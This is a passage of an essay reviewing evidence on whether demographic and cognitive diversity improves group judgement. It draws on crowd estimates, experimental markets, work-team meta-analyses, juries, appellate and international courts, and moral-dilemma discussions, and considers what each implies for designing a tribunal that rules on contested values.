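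That comparison mainly shows the value of averaging, since it sets 40 people against one. Krause and colleagues also report that a group of good performers can lose to a group of poor performers of the same size, and that adding diversity can help more than adding expertise. Suppose the jar holds 500 marbles. Three good guessers say 560, 570 and 580, which averages 570. Three others say 380, 400 and 700. Each of them is further off than any of the good guessers, but their average is about 493. Diversity here means different guesses, not different kinds of people, and no one could have known that the second group's errors would cancel without knowing the number of marbles. Krause and colleagues add that the benefit depended on the type of problem and that diversity alone is not enough.

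In *Demographically diverse crowds are typically not much wiser than homogeneous crowds* (2018), the psychologists Stephanie de Oliveira and Richard Nisbett asked whether errors cancel out when a crowd mixes different kinds of people. They averaged the answers of eight people at a time and compared socially mixed crowds with uniform ones. According to the University of Michigan's *Diversity only marginally boosts accuracy of group's predictions* (2018), the nine judgement tasks included predicting the points in a football game between rivals, the votes for presidential candidates and ratings of two dozen books. The mixed crowds were sometimes more accurate, but typically by a small margin.

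They identified three conditions that a small mixed crowd must meet to do better. Social identity must predict people's judgements, its effect must be at least moderate in size, and the groups' average answers must lie on opposite sides of the truth. In an invented example, two sets of fans predict how many points a team will score, and the true answer is 30. Within each set, individual predictions have a standard deviation of 10 points. Each crowd has eight members, and a mixed crowd has four from each set.

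| Average prediction of each set | Typical error of a uniform crowd | Typical error of a mixed crowd |
|---|---|---|
| 29 and 31 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| 25 and 35 | 6.1 | 3.5 |
| 33 and 35 | 4.6 or 6.1 | 5.3 |

Mixing can remove only the bias that members of one set share, which is one point in the first row. Most of the remaining error comes from individual scatter, which averaging reduces equally in both kinds of crowd. In the last row, both sets guess too high, so the mixed crowd does worse than the more accurate set would alone. De Oliveira and Nisbett found that social groups often differed much less than people expect, as in the first row.

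De Oliveira and Nisbett tested those expectations in a poster, *Overestimating the wisdom of socially diverse crowds*. They asked participants which kind of crowd would be most accurate, and 58% chose the mixed one for a political question, 56% for a football question and 84% for a question about attendance at a festival concert. Only 10% to 18% correctly answered that the kind of crowd would make no difference. The researchers then simulated crowds using participants' exaggerated ideas of how each social group would answer. Even on those assumptions, mixing the groups made almost no difference to accuracy on politics or football, though it reduced the error on concert attendance by about a quarter.

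Varying how people think has worked better than varying who they are. In the three experiments in *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity*, crowds that combined intuitive and analytical judgements were more accurate than crowds with only one kind. In the third, the analytical judges were individually more accurate than the intuitive ones, but the mixed crowd still beat the purely analytical one. This is probably because the two kinds of judge made less correlated errors, which the researchers measured in the first two experiments. The results are good evidence that cognitive diversity can outweigh ability among people, at least when their estimates are averaged. A tribunal could try this without changing its membership by asking some members for a first impression and others for a written analysis.

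### Ethnically mixed markets

One well-known experiment did find a large benefit from demographic diversity. In *Ethnic diversity deflates price bubbles*, Levine, Apfelbaum and colleagues (2014) set up small stock markets in Southeast Asia and North America. In Southeast Asia, the traders had training in business or finance. The uniform markets contained only members of the locally dominant ethnic group, and the mixed markets had at least one trader from a minority. Traders could see who else was in their market before it opened, but during trading they could not see or talk to one another, and they did not know who had made which offer.

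Traders all received enough information to calculate the shares' true value, and they earned money by trading well. Prices matched true values 58% better in the mixed markets. Bubbles in the uniform markets also burst more severely.

Minority traders had no information that the others lacked, so a wider range of knowledge cannot explain the result. Levine and colleagues think people put too much confidence in the decisions of others from their own ethnic group. Traders in uniform markets were more likely to accept offers, including offers well above the true value, and their pricing errors were more correlated. In *Ethnic diversity reduces risk of market bubbles* (2014), Apfelbaum says that the paper "speaks more to the perils of homogeneity than the virtues of diversity", because the largest effect was the loss of accuracy in uniform markets.

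The finance professor Jayanth Varma likes the theory but finds the experiment unconvincing. In *Ethnic diversity and price bubbles* (2014), he points out that no market consisted entirely of minority traders. Minority members who choose to train in finance may be unusually talented, so the mixed markets might have done better because they had better traders. He also notes that the uniform markets in Southeast Asia outperformed the mixed ones in North America, so differences between the participants mattered a great deal.

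Levine and colleagues partly answer this. Before trading began, they had each participant price shares alone in ten imaginary scenarios and found no difference between people in mixed and uniform markets. But nobody was paid for doing well on those scenarios, and skill at pricing is not the same as skill at trading. Markets made up only of Malay or only of Latino traders would be a better test.

The statistics imply that the experiment used about 30 markets, and no other team appears to have repeated it. Similar research gives some reason for caution. In *Do Experimental Asset Market Results Replicate?*, Huber, Holzmeister and colleagues (2025) used 166 new markets and 1,544 participants to retest 17 findings from four prominent studies. Only three of the 14 findings that were originally statistically significant replicated, and the average effect was 2.9% of its original size. According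 to FORRT's *Thar SHE Blows?*, an entry in a database of replications, the new data did not confirm an earlier finding that markets with more women have smaller bubbles. Huber and colleagues did confirm that experience reduces bubbles and that cognitive skill explains trading success. None of the findings they name concerns ethnic diversity, so their study does not refute Levine's result, which has apparently not been retested.

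### Collective intelligence and the share of women

Members of a tribunal would talk to one another, unlike these guessers and traders. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Anita Woolley and colleagues studied 699 people who talked as they worked on a variety of tasks in groups of two to five. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and the researchers called the underlying ability collective intelligence. It was only weakly related to the average intelligence of a group's members or the intelligence of its cleverest member. Groups scored higher if their members were good at reading other people's feelings, if they shared speaking time evenly and if they included more women.

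In *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021), Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor of collective intelligence, and concluded that how a group works together predicts this factor better than the members' individual skill does. Groups with more women again scored higher, and women's greater average social perceptiveness accounted for the link.

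Critics dispute both the general factor in group performance and its causes. In *The structure of group task performance* (2017), Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed data on group performance and found only weak support for such a factor. They suggested that it could arise if some groups made little effort on any task. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta, in *Smart groups of smart people* (2017), ran three studies with 312 people and found that individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. They found no benefit from having more women or from taking turns evenly.

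Riedl's much larger sample makes it hard to dismiss the importance of how a group works together, but the evidence on individual intelligence conflicts, so we can't assume that members' ability is unimportant. Even if Woolley and Riedl are right about women, their finding is not an argument for diversity. If more women are always better, the ideal group is entirely female and has no diversity of sex. And if social perceptiveness explains the benefit, a tribunal's founders could test candidates of either sex for that skill.

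### The average work team

The most comprehensive evidence on working teams comes from Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between team diversity and team performance*. They searched in 13 languages and combined 2,638 results from 615 reports. The study is a registered report, meaning they committed to their hypotheses and methods before they had the results.

The average correlations were positive but tiny. The last column of the table converts each one to the chance that the more diverse of two randomly chosen teams also performs better, assuming diversity and performance follow bell curves.

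| Kind of diversity | Average correlation with performance | Share of variation in performance explained | Chance that the more diverse team does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | 0.014 | 0.02% | 50.4% |
| Cognitive | 0.020 | 0.04% | 50.6% |
| Job-related | 0.042 | 0.18% | 51.3% |

Of two teams, the more demographically diverse one would therefore perform better about 504 times in 1,000. Wallrich and colleagues had decided in advance that a correlation below 0.1 would be too small to matter, and all three correlations were clearly below that. No type of demographic diversity they examined, including sex, age, nationality and ethnicity, had a correlation above 0.1.

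The average for demographic diversity may even be too high, because many significant negative results seem to have gone unpublished. Only about 32% of the expected number appeared in print, though that estimate is very uncertain.

The effects vary widely around these averages. Wallrich and colleagues estimate that 80% of the underlying correlations lie between −0.17 and 0.22. Across that range, the more diverse team's chance of doing better runs from about 45% to 57%. Diversity therefore seems to help in some settings and do harm in others, and the practical question is whether anyone can tell those settings apart.

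Wallrich and colleagues count differences in education, personality, values and intelligence as "cognitive" diversity, but most of their data in this category concern level of education or degree subject. The small correlation is therefore weak evidence about cognitive diversity in Hong and Page's sense. The demographic results are mostly about sex and age, with only 9% about race or ethnicity. Across all the data, 43% came from top management teams, and few of these teams resembled a panel of nine people hearing a case.

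### Where diversity helps more

If diverse teams have more ideas to draw on, they should gain most on difficult tasks. A meta-analysis of 13 studies by Bowers and colleagues (2000) found roughly this pattern: uniform teams did better on simple tasks and diverse teams did better on difficult ones. Wallrich and colleagues confirmed it only in part. Job-related and cognitive diversity had a more positive correlation with performance when the work was complex, but still below 0.1. Complexity made no significant difference to the effect of demographic diversity. (Their measure of complexity was how much education or professional expertise a task requires, which put professional sport in the most complex category.)

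The pattern was similar for research and creative work. The average correlation was 0.058 in research and development teams and 0.020 in other teams. It was 0.056 when the outcome was creativity or innovation. Job-related diversity accounted for much of this, and demographic diversity again did not contribute to the gain in creativity.

Culture mattered a little, in that diversity was less positively related to performance in countries where people accept large inequalities of power. This fits the idea that a different view is of no use if only the boss may speak, although a comparison between countries is weak evidence about what happens inside a team. Wallrich and colleagues had also planned to test two of the most popular explanations of why diversity works in some places and fails in others: whether team members feel safe to speak up, and whether the organisation values diversity. Although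 theirs is the largest meta-analysis on the subject, they had to drop both tests because too few studies reported the information.

Each factor that Wallrich and colleagues had planned to test explained less than 5% of the differences between results. A moderate amount of diversity might be best, in which case a straight-line correlation would miss the benefit. Several of the studies in the meta-analysis proposed this, but only one had properly tested whether performance starts to fall at high levels of diversity.

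### More ideas and more conflict

An average near zero could mean that diversity has almost no effect, or that it helps and harms teams by similar amounts. Psychologists call the harm a "process loss", which is the gap between what members could achieve with their combined abilities and what they actually achieve together.

Cultural diversity seems to have both effects. Günter Stahl and colleagues (2010) pooled 108 studies of multicultural teams and found that such teams were more creative but had more conflict over the task and felt less united. Wallrich and colleagues list Stahl's average correlations as 0.16 for creativity and −0.02 for performance, the latter indistinguishable from zero. Under the same assumptions as before, the more culturally diverse of two teams would be more creative 55% of the time and perform better about half the time.

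Later work found similar results. A 2021 meta-analysis by Triana and colleagues examined diversity in personality, values and culture. According to Wallrich and colleagues, it found that such diversity had a correlation of 0.14 with conflict, −0.13 with good teamwork and −0.01 with performance. Traylor, Dinh and colleagues combined 406 results from 38,304 teams and found that demographic diversity was associated with more social categorisation, the tendency to sort colleagues into "us" and "them".

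This matters for a tribunal because it must both generate ideas and reach decisions. When it drafts rules or looks for overlooked considerations, extra ideas are useful and may justify some conflict. When it has to settle on a verdict, more ideas may no longer help, while the conflict continues. Diversity may therefore help more with generating ideas than with agreeing on one. Wallrich and colleagues predicted this but found no significant difference, though they had few studies with which to test it.

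### Does the mixture matter, or only the members?

In *Solitary movement style predicts collective foraging*, Higashi (October 2026) separated the quality of a group's members from the way they combine. The study reanalysed three public datasets, with 621, 128 and 1,133 participants, in which people searched a virtual world for something valuable. They tracked a moving target in three dimensions in one, dug for rewards in the video game Minecraft in another, and looked for an invisible scoring zone on a flat screen in the third.

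Higashi predicted how well each group would do from measurements of its individual members. In the Minecraft data, for example, he used the average reward that members had earned when playing alone. In all three datasets the correlation between predicted and actual performance was 0.55, so of two groups, the one predicted to do better would do so about 69% of the time. Adding information about how much the members differed from one another did not improve the predictions. Pooling the datasets, he concluded that any effect of these differences could change the correlation by no more than 0.06.

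For the tracking task, he also ran the simulation after replacing each group's members with identical copies of their average. The predictions were almost as good, with a correlation of 0.54 instead of 0.55. But on the ring, replacing a varied group with identical solvers would remove most of its advantage.

The result is strong evidence that members' ability matters in tasks like these, but it covers only some kinds of difference. Higashi measured how people moved and how well they scored, not their demographic backgrounds or how they represented a problem. Foragers who differ in how much they run may not have complementary skills like those of the technician and the accountant in the New Haven bridge example.

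He also found that some people consistently followed others who were succeeding, but nothing in their behaviour when alone predicted this. Trial cases that candidates answer at home would similarly not show how they respond to colleagues. Higashi calculates that an experiment would need about 36 groups to detect the effect of members' average quality, but about 2,200 to detect an effect of the mixture as large as 0.06. Many small studies of team composition may therefore have had little chance of detecting a real effect.

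### When nobody can check the answer

In most of these tasks, unlike in rulings on abhorrence, someone can eventually find out who was right, and often the members can see it for themselves as they work. In the tracking task that Higashi reanalysed, the original researchers had found that groups outperformed lone individuals only when members could see how well the others were scoring.

*The more the merrier?* (Amir, Amir and colleagues, 2018) directly studied how much depends on recognising a right answer. Each of the 296 participants tried either to find a closed route that visits every point in a network once or to choose a winning move in a strategy game. In the hard versions, fewer than one person in five solved either puzzle. A proposed route is easy to check, but checking a move means working out every possible reply. Among people who had failed to solve the puzzle, 88% accepted a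 correct route when they saw one, but only 36% accepted a correct move. They rejected a wrong route 94% of the time and a wrong move 45% of the time.

Amir and colleagues then used these figures to simulate groups that choose by majority. Larger groups always did better on the route puzzle, but on the game, performance peaked at 12 members and then declined. A larger group was more likely to contain someone with the right move, but also more likely to contain a majority that would reject it.

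They worked out where the boundary lies. Let *s* be the share of people who can solve the problem, and assume that these people always judge other answers correctly. If the rest judge an answer correctly with probability *v*, a random member does so with probability *s* + (1 − *s*)*v*. Large groups succeed only if this is above one half, which requires

*v* > (0.5 − *s*) / (1 − *s*).

If one person in ten can solve the problem, the others must judge answers correctly more than 44% of the time. Most people who failed at the game lacked the "oracle" that Landemore's argument relies on, even though the game had a definite right answer.

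Amir and colleagues tested people who did not talk to one another. If they had, a good explanation might have persuaded some of those who rejected the right move. Amir and colleagues also distinguished jury verdicts from their puzzles, because a jury may not have enough information to establish the truth. A moral ruling is at least as difficult, since people can have all the facts and still disagree. Amir and colleagues suggest letting a crowd propose answers and a panel of experts choose among them, but that works only if someone can identify the experts.

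Market discipline is also hard to carry over to a tribunal. In Levine's markets, traders who doubted the others' prices could calculate the true value, and they lost money if they ignored it. Diversity might make members of a tribunal similarly sceptical of one another, which could stop them from adopting a shared prejudice too quickly. But they have no true value to calculate, so their doubts could lead them away from a correct ruling as easily as from a mistaken one.

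The results also depend on how performance is measured. An earlier meta-analysis by van Dijk and colleagues (2012) found that demographic diversity had a small negative correlation with performance (−0.05) when people rated the teams, but no significant correlation when researchers used objective measures. Wallrich and colleagues found a difference in the same direction, though less consistently. Raters may mark mixed teams down because they dislike them or because they mistake visible disagreement for failure. A tribunal's rulings could not be checked against an objective measure, so its reputation for accuracy could depend on what observers already thought of its members or of the values it had excluded.

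## Studies of juries and judicial panels

Courts are the existing institutions most like a value tribunal. A few people hear the same arguments, discuss them and vote, and they can't check their decision afterwards against a known right answer. Courts also keep records, so researchers can compare the decisions of mixed and uniform groups.

Simple comparisons of diverse and homogeneous groups are misleading because members are often chosen for reasons related to the case. If defence lawyers work hardest to seat Black jurors when the evidence against a Black client is weak, juries with Black members will acquit more often even if race has no effect on anyone's vote. Researchers therefore look for juries and panels whose members were chosen at random. Both kinds of group then get a similar mix of strong and weak cases, so a consistent difference in their rulings is probably due to who is in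 them.

### Mock juries

In *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making*, Sommers (2006) controlled the racial makeup of 29 six-person mock juries in Michigan. Fifteen had four white and two Black members, and fourteen were all white. Most of the participants were on real jury duty at the time. They watched a 30-minute summary of the trial of a Black man accused of sexual assault, and each privately wrote down a verdict. The juries then had up to an hour to agree on one.

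| Measure | Mixed juries | All-white juries |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes of discussion | 50.7 | 38.5 |
| Case facts raised, out of 46 | 30.5 | 25.9 |
| Factual errors | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| White jurors voting guilty before discussion | 33.8% | 50.5% |

Mixed juries covered more of the evidence mainly because their white members raised more facts. White jurors raised 5.3 new facts each on mixed juries and 4.3 on all-white ones. Black jurors raised 4.7 each, though they did raise more points about race. White jurors also made fewer errors on mixed juries, about 0.7 each compared with 1.2. Someone brought up racism in five of the all-white juries, and in all five another member objected that it was irrelevant. Racism came up in nine mixed juries, and someone made that objection in only two.

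The last row of the table is the most surprising, because white jurors wrote down their private verdicts before anyone had discussed the case, although they could see who else was on their jury. Sommers suggests that the prospect of deliberating with Black jurors made white jurors more anxious to avoid prejudice, and so more careful with the evidence. He did not measure that anxiety, and he accepts that the white jurors may just have wanted the group's approval.

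The experiment provides almost no evidence about final verdicts, because only one jury convicted. It also had no white defendant for comparison, so the white jurors may have been lenient because they set aside a bias or because they overcorrected for one. The factual errors are better evidence, since anyone can check them against the video. The mixed juries did better on that measure, which covers only part of a jury's job.

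With 29 juries, though, the estimates are imprecise, and the true difference in facts raised could plausibly be anywhere from almost none to about nine. The people who coded the discussions could see each jury's racial make-up, although they did not know what Sommers expected to find. Few other studies are available to check the result against. An earlier experiment that Sommers cites used only ten student juries, and Carlton Fields' *Rating the Performance of Diverse Juries*, a later interview with him on a law firm's website, describes his study as still one of the few on its subject.

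### Panels of three judges

Federal appeals in the United States normally go to panels of three judges, whom the courts assign nearly at random. A judge who differs from the other two can be outvoted, so the more important question is whether that judge's presence changes how the others vote. Political scientists call this influence a panel effect.

In *Untangling the Causal Effects of Sex on Judging*, Boyd, Epstein and Martin (2010) looked for panel effects in 13 areas of law, from abortion to disability. They used matching because judges are not assigned perfectly at random and women on these courts were on average more liberal than men. They estimated how likely each vote was to come from a mixed panel, using facts such as the judge's ideology and the court's location. They then compared men's votes on mixed panels with men's votes on all-male panels that had similar estimates.

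"Untangling the Causal Effects of Sex on Judging" (Boyd, Epstein and Martin, 2010) found a consistent effect of judges' sex in only one area of law, sex discrimination in employment. Male judges were 12 to 14 percentage points more likely to side with the person alleging discrimination when a woman was on the panel. Female judges were about 10 points more likely to do so than comparable male judges.

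Testing 13 areas at the usual 5% threshold gives about an even chance of finding at least one false effect, if the tests are independent. This is very unlikely to explain the effect on male colleagues, since the estimate is more than four times its standard error. The difference between men's and women's own votes is only about twice its standard error and might well be a fluke. The lack of an effect in other areas is also uncertain where the samples are small. Boyd and her colleagues had only 270 men's votes on abortion, for example, and an effect of 12 points could easily go unnoticed in a sample of that size.

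Kastellec (2013), in *Racial Diversity and Judicial Influence on Appellate Courts*, found a larger effect in a smaller set of cases. He studied 182 challenges to race-based affirmative action programmes between 1971 and 2008. Panels without a Black judge upheld the programme 53% of the time, and panels with at least one upheld it 90% of the time (27 of 30 cases). Black judges voted to uphold 94% of the time, so their own votes explain part of the difference. But after matching, judges who were not Black were also 25 to 30 percentage points more likely to uphold a programme when they sat with a Black judge.

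The near-random assignment makes a causal reading plausible, but the sample includes only 18 Black judges and 58 votes by colleagues who sat with them. Nine in ten of the Black judges' votes came from Democrats, so Kastellec's result mainly compares a Black Democrat with a Democrat of another race. He ran the same analysis on Hispanic judges and found that they neither voted more liberally than white judges nor changed their colleagues' votes.

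### Why one judge changes the others' votes

Boyd and her colleagues favour the explanation that one judge may sway the other two by telling them something they did not know, because it fits both of their results. Women who have worked in a male-dominated profession may know more about discrimination at work, and their colleagues may trust them on it, but they have no such advantage in most other areas of law. The rival theories fit less well. If women had a different moral outlook, they should rule differently from men in nearly every area. If they acted as representatives of women, they should also differ on abortion, and men would have no particular reason to follow them. If legal training made all judges alike, men and women should not differ in any area.

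Sexual harassment cases are hard for the information theory to explain. Women judges presumably know more about harassment too, but Boyd and her colleagues found no effect in 952 votes by men in these cases. Kastellec calls this puzzling and cites a study with more harassment cases that did find a difference between men and women.

*Trailblazers and Those That Followed* supports a version of the theory in which sex matters only indirectly, through experience. It found that women were more likely than men to side with plaintiffs in sex discrimination cases only among judges who graduated from law school between 1954 and 1975, when women faced open hostility there. Among later graduates, men and women voted alike. If that is right, founders of a tribunal who want this kind of knowledge should look for people who have had the experience, because a quota for women would become a less and less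 reliable way to find them.

Colleagues might also change their votes without being persuaded. A judge who disagrees can threaten to dissent, and the others might give way because a dissent makes work for everyone and may attract a higher court's attention. Or the judges might bargain, with one giving up a point in return for a concession elsewhere in the ruling.

Kastellec tested part of this by looking at the judges least inclined to uphold affirmative action, Republicans who were not Black.

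| The Republican judge's two colleagues | Votes to uphold |
|---|---|
| Two Republicans, neither Black | 36% |
| A Republican and a Democrat, neither Black | about the same |
| Two Democrats, neither Black | 67% |
| A Black Democrat and a Democrat who was not Black | 80% |
| A Black Democrat and a Republican who was not Black | 86% |

Democrats who were not Black voted to uphold about 70% of the time, three-quarters as often as Black judges. If Republicans were simply deferring to a colleague's vote, one such Democrat should have had roughly three-quarters as much influence as a Black judge, but had almost none. This is evidence against simple deference. It is weaker evidence against the threat of dissent, because Black judges may have cared more about these cases and made more credible threats. The bottom two rows rest on very few votes.

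The remaining explanations are argument and mere presence, which Kastellec could not tell apart because judges deliberate in private. The way Sommers's white jurors voted before anyone had spoken makes an effect of mere presence more plausible. Justice Antonin Scalia said that Thurgood Marshall, the first Black member of the Supreme Court, "could be a persuasive force just by sitting there".

These explanations have different consequences for a value tribunal. If members need information, a witness can supply it without having a vote. If members think more carefully when certain people are in the room, those people may have to be fellow members, because jurors and judges do not have to justify themselves to a witness. If members are bargaining or avoiding a dissent, a mixed tribunal will reach different rulings even though no one has judged better, and the size of the change will depend on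 the voting rule.

### Who chooses the judges

More recent work casts doubt on how far judges' sex and race predict their rulings. Copus, Hübert and Pellaton (2025), in *Trading Diversity?*, examined every civil rights case filed in 20 federal trial courts over several decades. One judge normally handles each case in these courts, so the study measures differences between judges, not panel effects. A major strength is that it includes disputes that the parties settled, which studies of published appeals leave out. Parties may settle because of the judge assigned to them.

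Among judges appointed by Democratic presidents, women and judges of colour did not produce statistically significantly different outcomes from white men. Among Republican appointees, they produced more conservative outcomes than white men did. Copus and his colleagues explain this as a bargain. Democrats want a more diverse judiciary, so a Republican president can offer them a woman or a judge of colour and get a more conservative judge confirmed in return.

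This does not refute Boyd's result, which concerns one kind of civil rights case and the votes of colleagues on a panel, but it points to a risk in appointing a tribunal. If rival factions negotiate over the seats, one faction can concede on demographic diversity in exchange for members closer to its values. The tribunal would then look more varied, and its rulings would shift in a direction that nobody had predicted from its members' backgrounds.

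### International courts

The International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, has the kind of membership that people often propose for a value tribunal. Its 15 judges come from 15 countries, and its statute calls for the world's main legal systems to be represented. In *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?* (2005), Eric Posner and Miguel de Figueiredo analysed the judges' votes and found strong evidence that judges favour their own countries, which they supported about 90% of the time. The judges also favoured countries about as rich as their own. The evidence that they favoured countries with similar political systems was weaker, and the evidence on language and religion was weaker still.

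Bias is the likelier explanation for judges siding with their own countries, because having a judge on the bench would not give a country the better case nine times out of ten. The states that came to court were not chosen at random, however, so a judge's country may sometimes have had the better case. The court lets these judges sit, and a state with no judge of its own nationality on the bench can appoint one for the case. This balances one partial vote with another, and a value tribunal could do the same instead of requiring recusal. It would keep members who have first-hand knowledge of the disputed value, but two members' votes would be predictable.

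Erik Voeten reached a more favourable conclusion about the European Court of Human Rights in *The Impartiality of International Judges* (2008). He studied dissents, which show how judges who heard the same case disagreed. He found no evidence of systematic cultural or geopolitical bias, though judges with insecure careers seemed somewhat more likely to favour their own governments. Judges from formerly socialist countries were more likely to find violations by their own governments and by other formerly socialist ones. Voeten thinks they wanted to correct a kind of injustice they knew well.

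This resembles the finding about women who went to law school before 1975. In both cases, people who had lived under an unjust arrangement were more likely to rule against it, as standpoint theory would predict. Neither study can show that they were right to do so more often. Someone who has suffered one kind of wrong may recognise it where others miss it, or may see it where it is absent.

In *Gender Justice or Just Gender?* (2007), Kimi King and Megan Greening studied sentences for sexual violence at the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. They found that panels with women on them gave heavier sentences to defendants who had assaulted women, while all-male panels gave heavier sentences to those who had assaulted men. The tribunal indicted only 161 people in total, and fewer for sexual violence, so the result rests on a small number of cases, which varied greatly in gravity.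 If the result is real, it suggests that male and female judges each took more seriously the harm that could have happened to them. A mixed panel might then treat male and female victims more equally, even though nobody can say how many years any of these crimes deserved.

### Changed verdicts and better verdicts

Nearly all of these studies measure whether a group's membership changes its rulings, but few can measure whether it makes them more correct. A Scholars Strategy Network summary of research on courts states that diverse panels deliberate better and produce better-developed opinions. The appeal-court studies above counted votes, which cannot establish either claim. Kastellec says he cannot tell whether panels with a Black judge were more likely to reach the right answer. Someone who thinks affirmative action is unconstitutional could conclude from his results that diversity leads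 courts into error.

Jury verdicts can be partly tested without knowing which ones are correct. A verdict should not depend on the defendant's race, so if it does, something has gone wrong. In *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials* (2012), Shamena Anwar, Patrick Bayer and Randi Hjalmarsson applied this test to more than 700 felony trials in two Florida counties.

They compared the pools of about 27 people from which each jury came, rather than the juries themselves, because lawyers help to choose a jury by rejecting some of the candidates. Which residents turn up on a given day is largely a matter of chance and is unrelated to the strength of the case.

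| Jury pool | Black defendants convicted | White defendants convicted |
|---|---|---|
| No Black members | 81% | 66% |
| At least one Black member | 71% | 73% |

With adjustments for other differences between cases, the racial gap under all-white pools was 16 points. It disappeared when the pool had at least one Black member. That person often did not end up on the jury, but could still have affected who did. For instance, a prosecutor who used a challenge to remove a Black candidate would have one fewer to use on someone else.

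The mixed pools led to more convictions of white defendants, so they were not simply more lenient. Random assignment gave the two kinds of pool similar defendants, so the conviction rates of 81% and 71% for Black defendants cannot both be right.

It is harder to say which pools led to more wrong verdicts. Suppose the evidence justified convicting 70% of defendants of each race. Then for every 100 Black and 100 white defendants, the all-white pools led to at least 15 errors (11 wrongful convictions and 4 wrongful acquittals), and the mixed pools led to at least 4. The mixed pools also have the lower minimum if the correct rate for both races is anywhere from 65% to 79%. But if prosecutors brought stronger cases against Black defendants, and the evidence justified convicting 81% of them and 66% of white defendants, the all-white pools could have been right every time. This seems unlikely, and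 I think the Florida study is the best evidence from any court that mixing a group improved its verdicts. That conclusion still depends on assuming that the cases against Black and white defendants were similarly strong, which the verdicts alone cannot confirm.

In *Can Racial Diversity among Judges Affect Sentencing Outcomes?*, Harris (2023) found a similar narrowing among judges who sentence alone. As the share of Black judges in a courthouse rose, white judges became less likely to send Black defendants to prison, and the gap between Black and white defendants shrank. Kastellec (2020) observes that such an effect probably comes from a more general influence of diversity rather than from a colleague stepping into a particular case. The causal evidence is weaker than in Florida because a courthouse's judges are not drawn at random each day, and other things may have changed as its membership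 did.

A value tribunal could test itself in the same way. Panels drawn by lot would receive one of two petitions describing the same practice, one attributing it to a familiar religion and the other to an unfamiliar one. If panels condemned the practice more often when it was attributed to the unfamiliar religion, and the gap was smaller for mixed panels, the founders would have some evidence that mixing reduced prejudice against the unfamiliar religion. The test would not detect prejudice against the practice itself, because that prejudice would affect both petitions equally.

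## Experiments on groups that judge moral questions

Experimenters who study moral judgement, like researchers who study courts, have no set of known right answers to check judgements against. They can record whether a group agrees or changes its mind, but to say whether it judged well they need a substitute for the right answer, and a group can do well on any of the usual substitutes and still be wrong.

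| Substitute | What counts as judging well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Giving the same verdict in cases that are morally alike | A panel that condemns every unfamiliar practice is perfectly consistent |
| Resistance to framing | Giving the same verdict when only the wording changes | A prejudice against the practice itself may not depend on the wording |
| Stability after reflection | Keeping a verdict after thinking it over | A fanatic may never change their mind |
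| Reasons considered | Raising more or better arguments | Clever people can argue well for a terrible conclusion |
| Agreement with later consensus | Holding views that most people come to share | Later generations may be wrong too, and a tribunal cannot wait for them |

Framing could matter a good deal for an international tribunal. Keshmirian's doctoral dissertation, *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups* (2021), cites research in which people were less likely to put a moral rule before the best outcome when they read moral dilemmas in a foreign language. Tribunal members who all worked in English might therefore rule differently than they would in their first languages. If they did, at least one of the two rulings would be wrong, but we could not tell which from the difference alone.

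Reflection can shift people's moral judgments in different directions. Keshmirian cites several studies in which deliberation made people more utilitarian, meaning readier to break a moral rule for the greater good. But *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports that people who thought about the reasons for their choices became more sensitive to moral rules and no more sensitive to consequences. People's judgments after reflection may depend on how they were asked to reflect.

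Scoring people's reasons seems more promising, since groups did better than individuals on a standard test of moral reasoning in a 1982 study that Keshmirian cites. McAuliffe and McCullough (2019) argue in *Moral reasoning performance determines epistemic peerdom* that the quality of people's reasoning should affect how much their disagreement troubles us. But whoever writes a test of moral reasoning must first decide which reasons are good, and two people who disagree about eternal punishment may disagree about that too.

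Later consensus is partly predictable. Jansson, Eriksson and colleagues (2019) predicted that opinions better supported by arguments about harm and fairness would gain ground over time among both liberals and conservatives. A researcher could use such a prediction to score a group's verdicts now instead of waiting fifty years. The score would measure how well the group predicts public opinion, which is the same as moral accuracy only if public opinion is improving.

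### How groups of three reach agreement

Most experiments avoid the problem by measuring agreement instead. The largest, reported in *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues, 2019), used the audiences at two conferences. The analysis covered 3,288 people in Buenos Aires and 582 in Vancouver, all in groups of three.

The Buenos Aires audience heard four stories. In one, a couple ended a healthy pregnancy at 20 weeks. In another, parents smothered their crying baby so that soldiers would not find and kill the whole family. Each person privately rated how acceptable the action was, from 0 to 10, and how confident they were. The groups then had two minutes per story to agree on a rating or record that they could not. Finally, everyone in Buenos Aires gave a second private rating.

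These questions were divisive. Depending on the story, between 34% and 56% of people chose 0 or 10. The Buenos Aires groups still agreed in about 73% of debates, a figure inferred from the degrees of freedom in the published statistics. People may underestimate how often groups agree. In Niella and Hodges (2020), *Polarized Moral and Political Discussions*, pairs who discussed a moral issue face to face agreed more often than other people expected when they imagined such conversations.

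Navajas and colleagues compared two explanations of how groups agree. If the minority gives in to the majority, groups that start with two similar ratings and one outlier should agree most easily. If someone in the middle mediates, groups with evenly spaced ratings should do better. Among groups with the same range of opinions, those with evenly spaced ratings agreed more often. Agreement was also more likely when the person in the middle was confident, and that person's rating had the most influence on the group's. Navajas and colleagues call such people "confident grays". Of those who gave a rating of 5, 29% put their confidence at 8 or more.

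This is good evidence that moderates matter, but the researchers did not assign anyone to be moderate or confident, so confident moderates may also be unusually persuasive or likeable. Part of the advantage of evenly spaced groups might be statistical, because people who rate a story twice tend to drift towards the middle even without discussion. But drift cannot explain everything, because 45.5% of people with extreme ratings changed their minds after discussion, compared with 12.8% in a control experiment without it.

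Discussion also made people more confident, by an average of 0.52 points when their group agreed and 0.21 when it did not. The experiment gave no evidence that people had become more likely to be right in either case.

A tribunal that wanted unanimous rulings might therefore look for a confident moderate, but the compromise its members reach could still be wrong. Suppose one member thinks eternal punishment is fully acceptable, another thinks it wholly unacceptable, and a third persuades them to settle on sentences of a thousand years. All three have accepted something that may be abhorrent, and they may now be more confident in their judgment.

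### Like-minded groups and mixed groups

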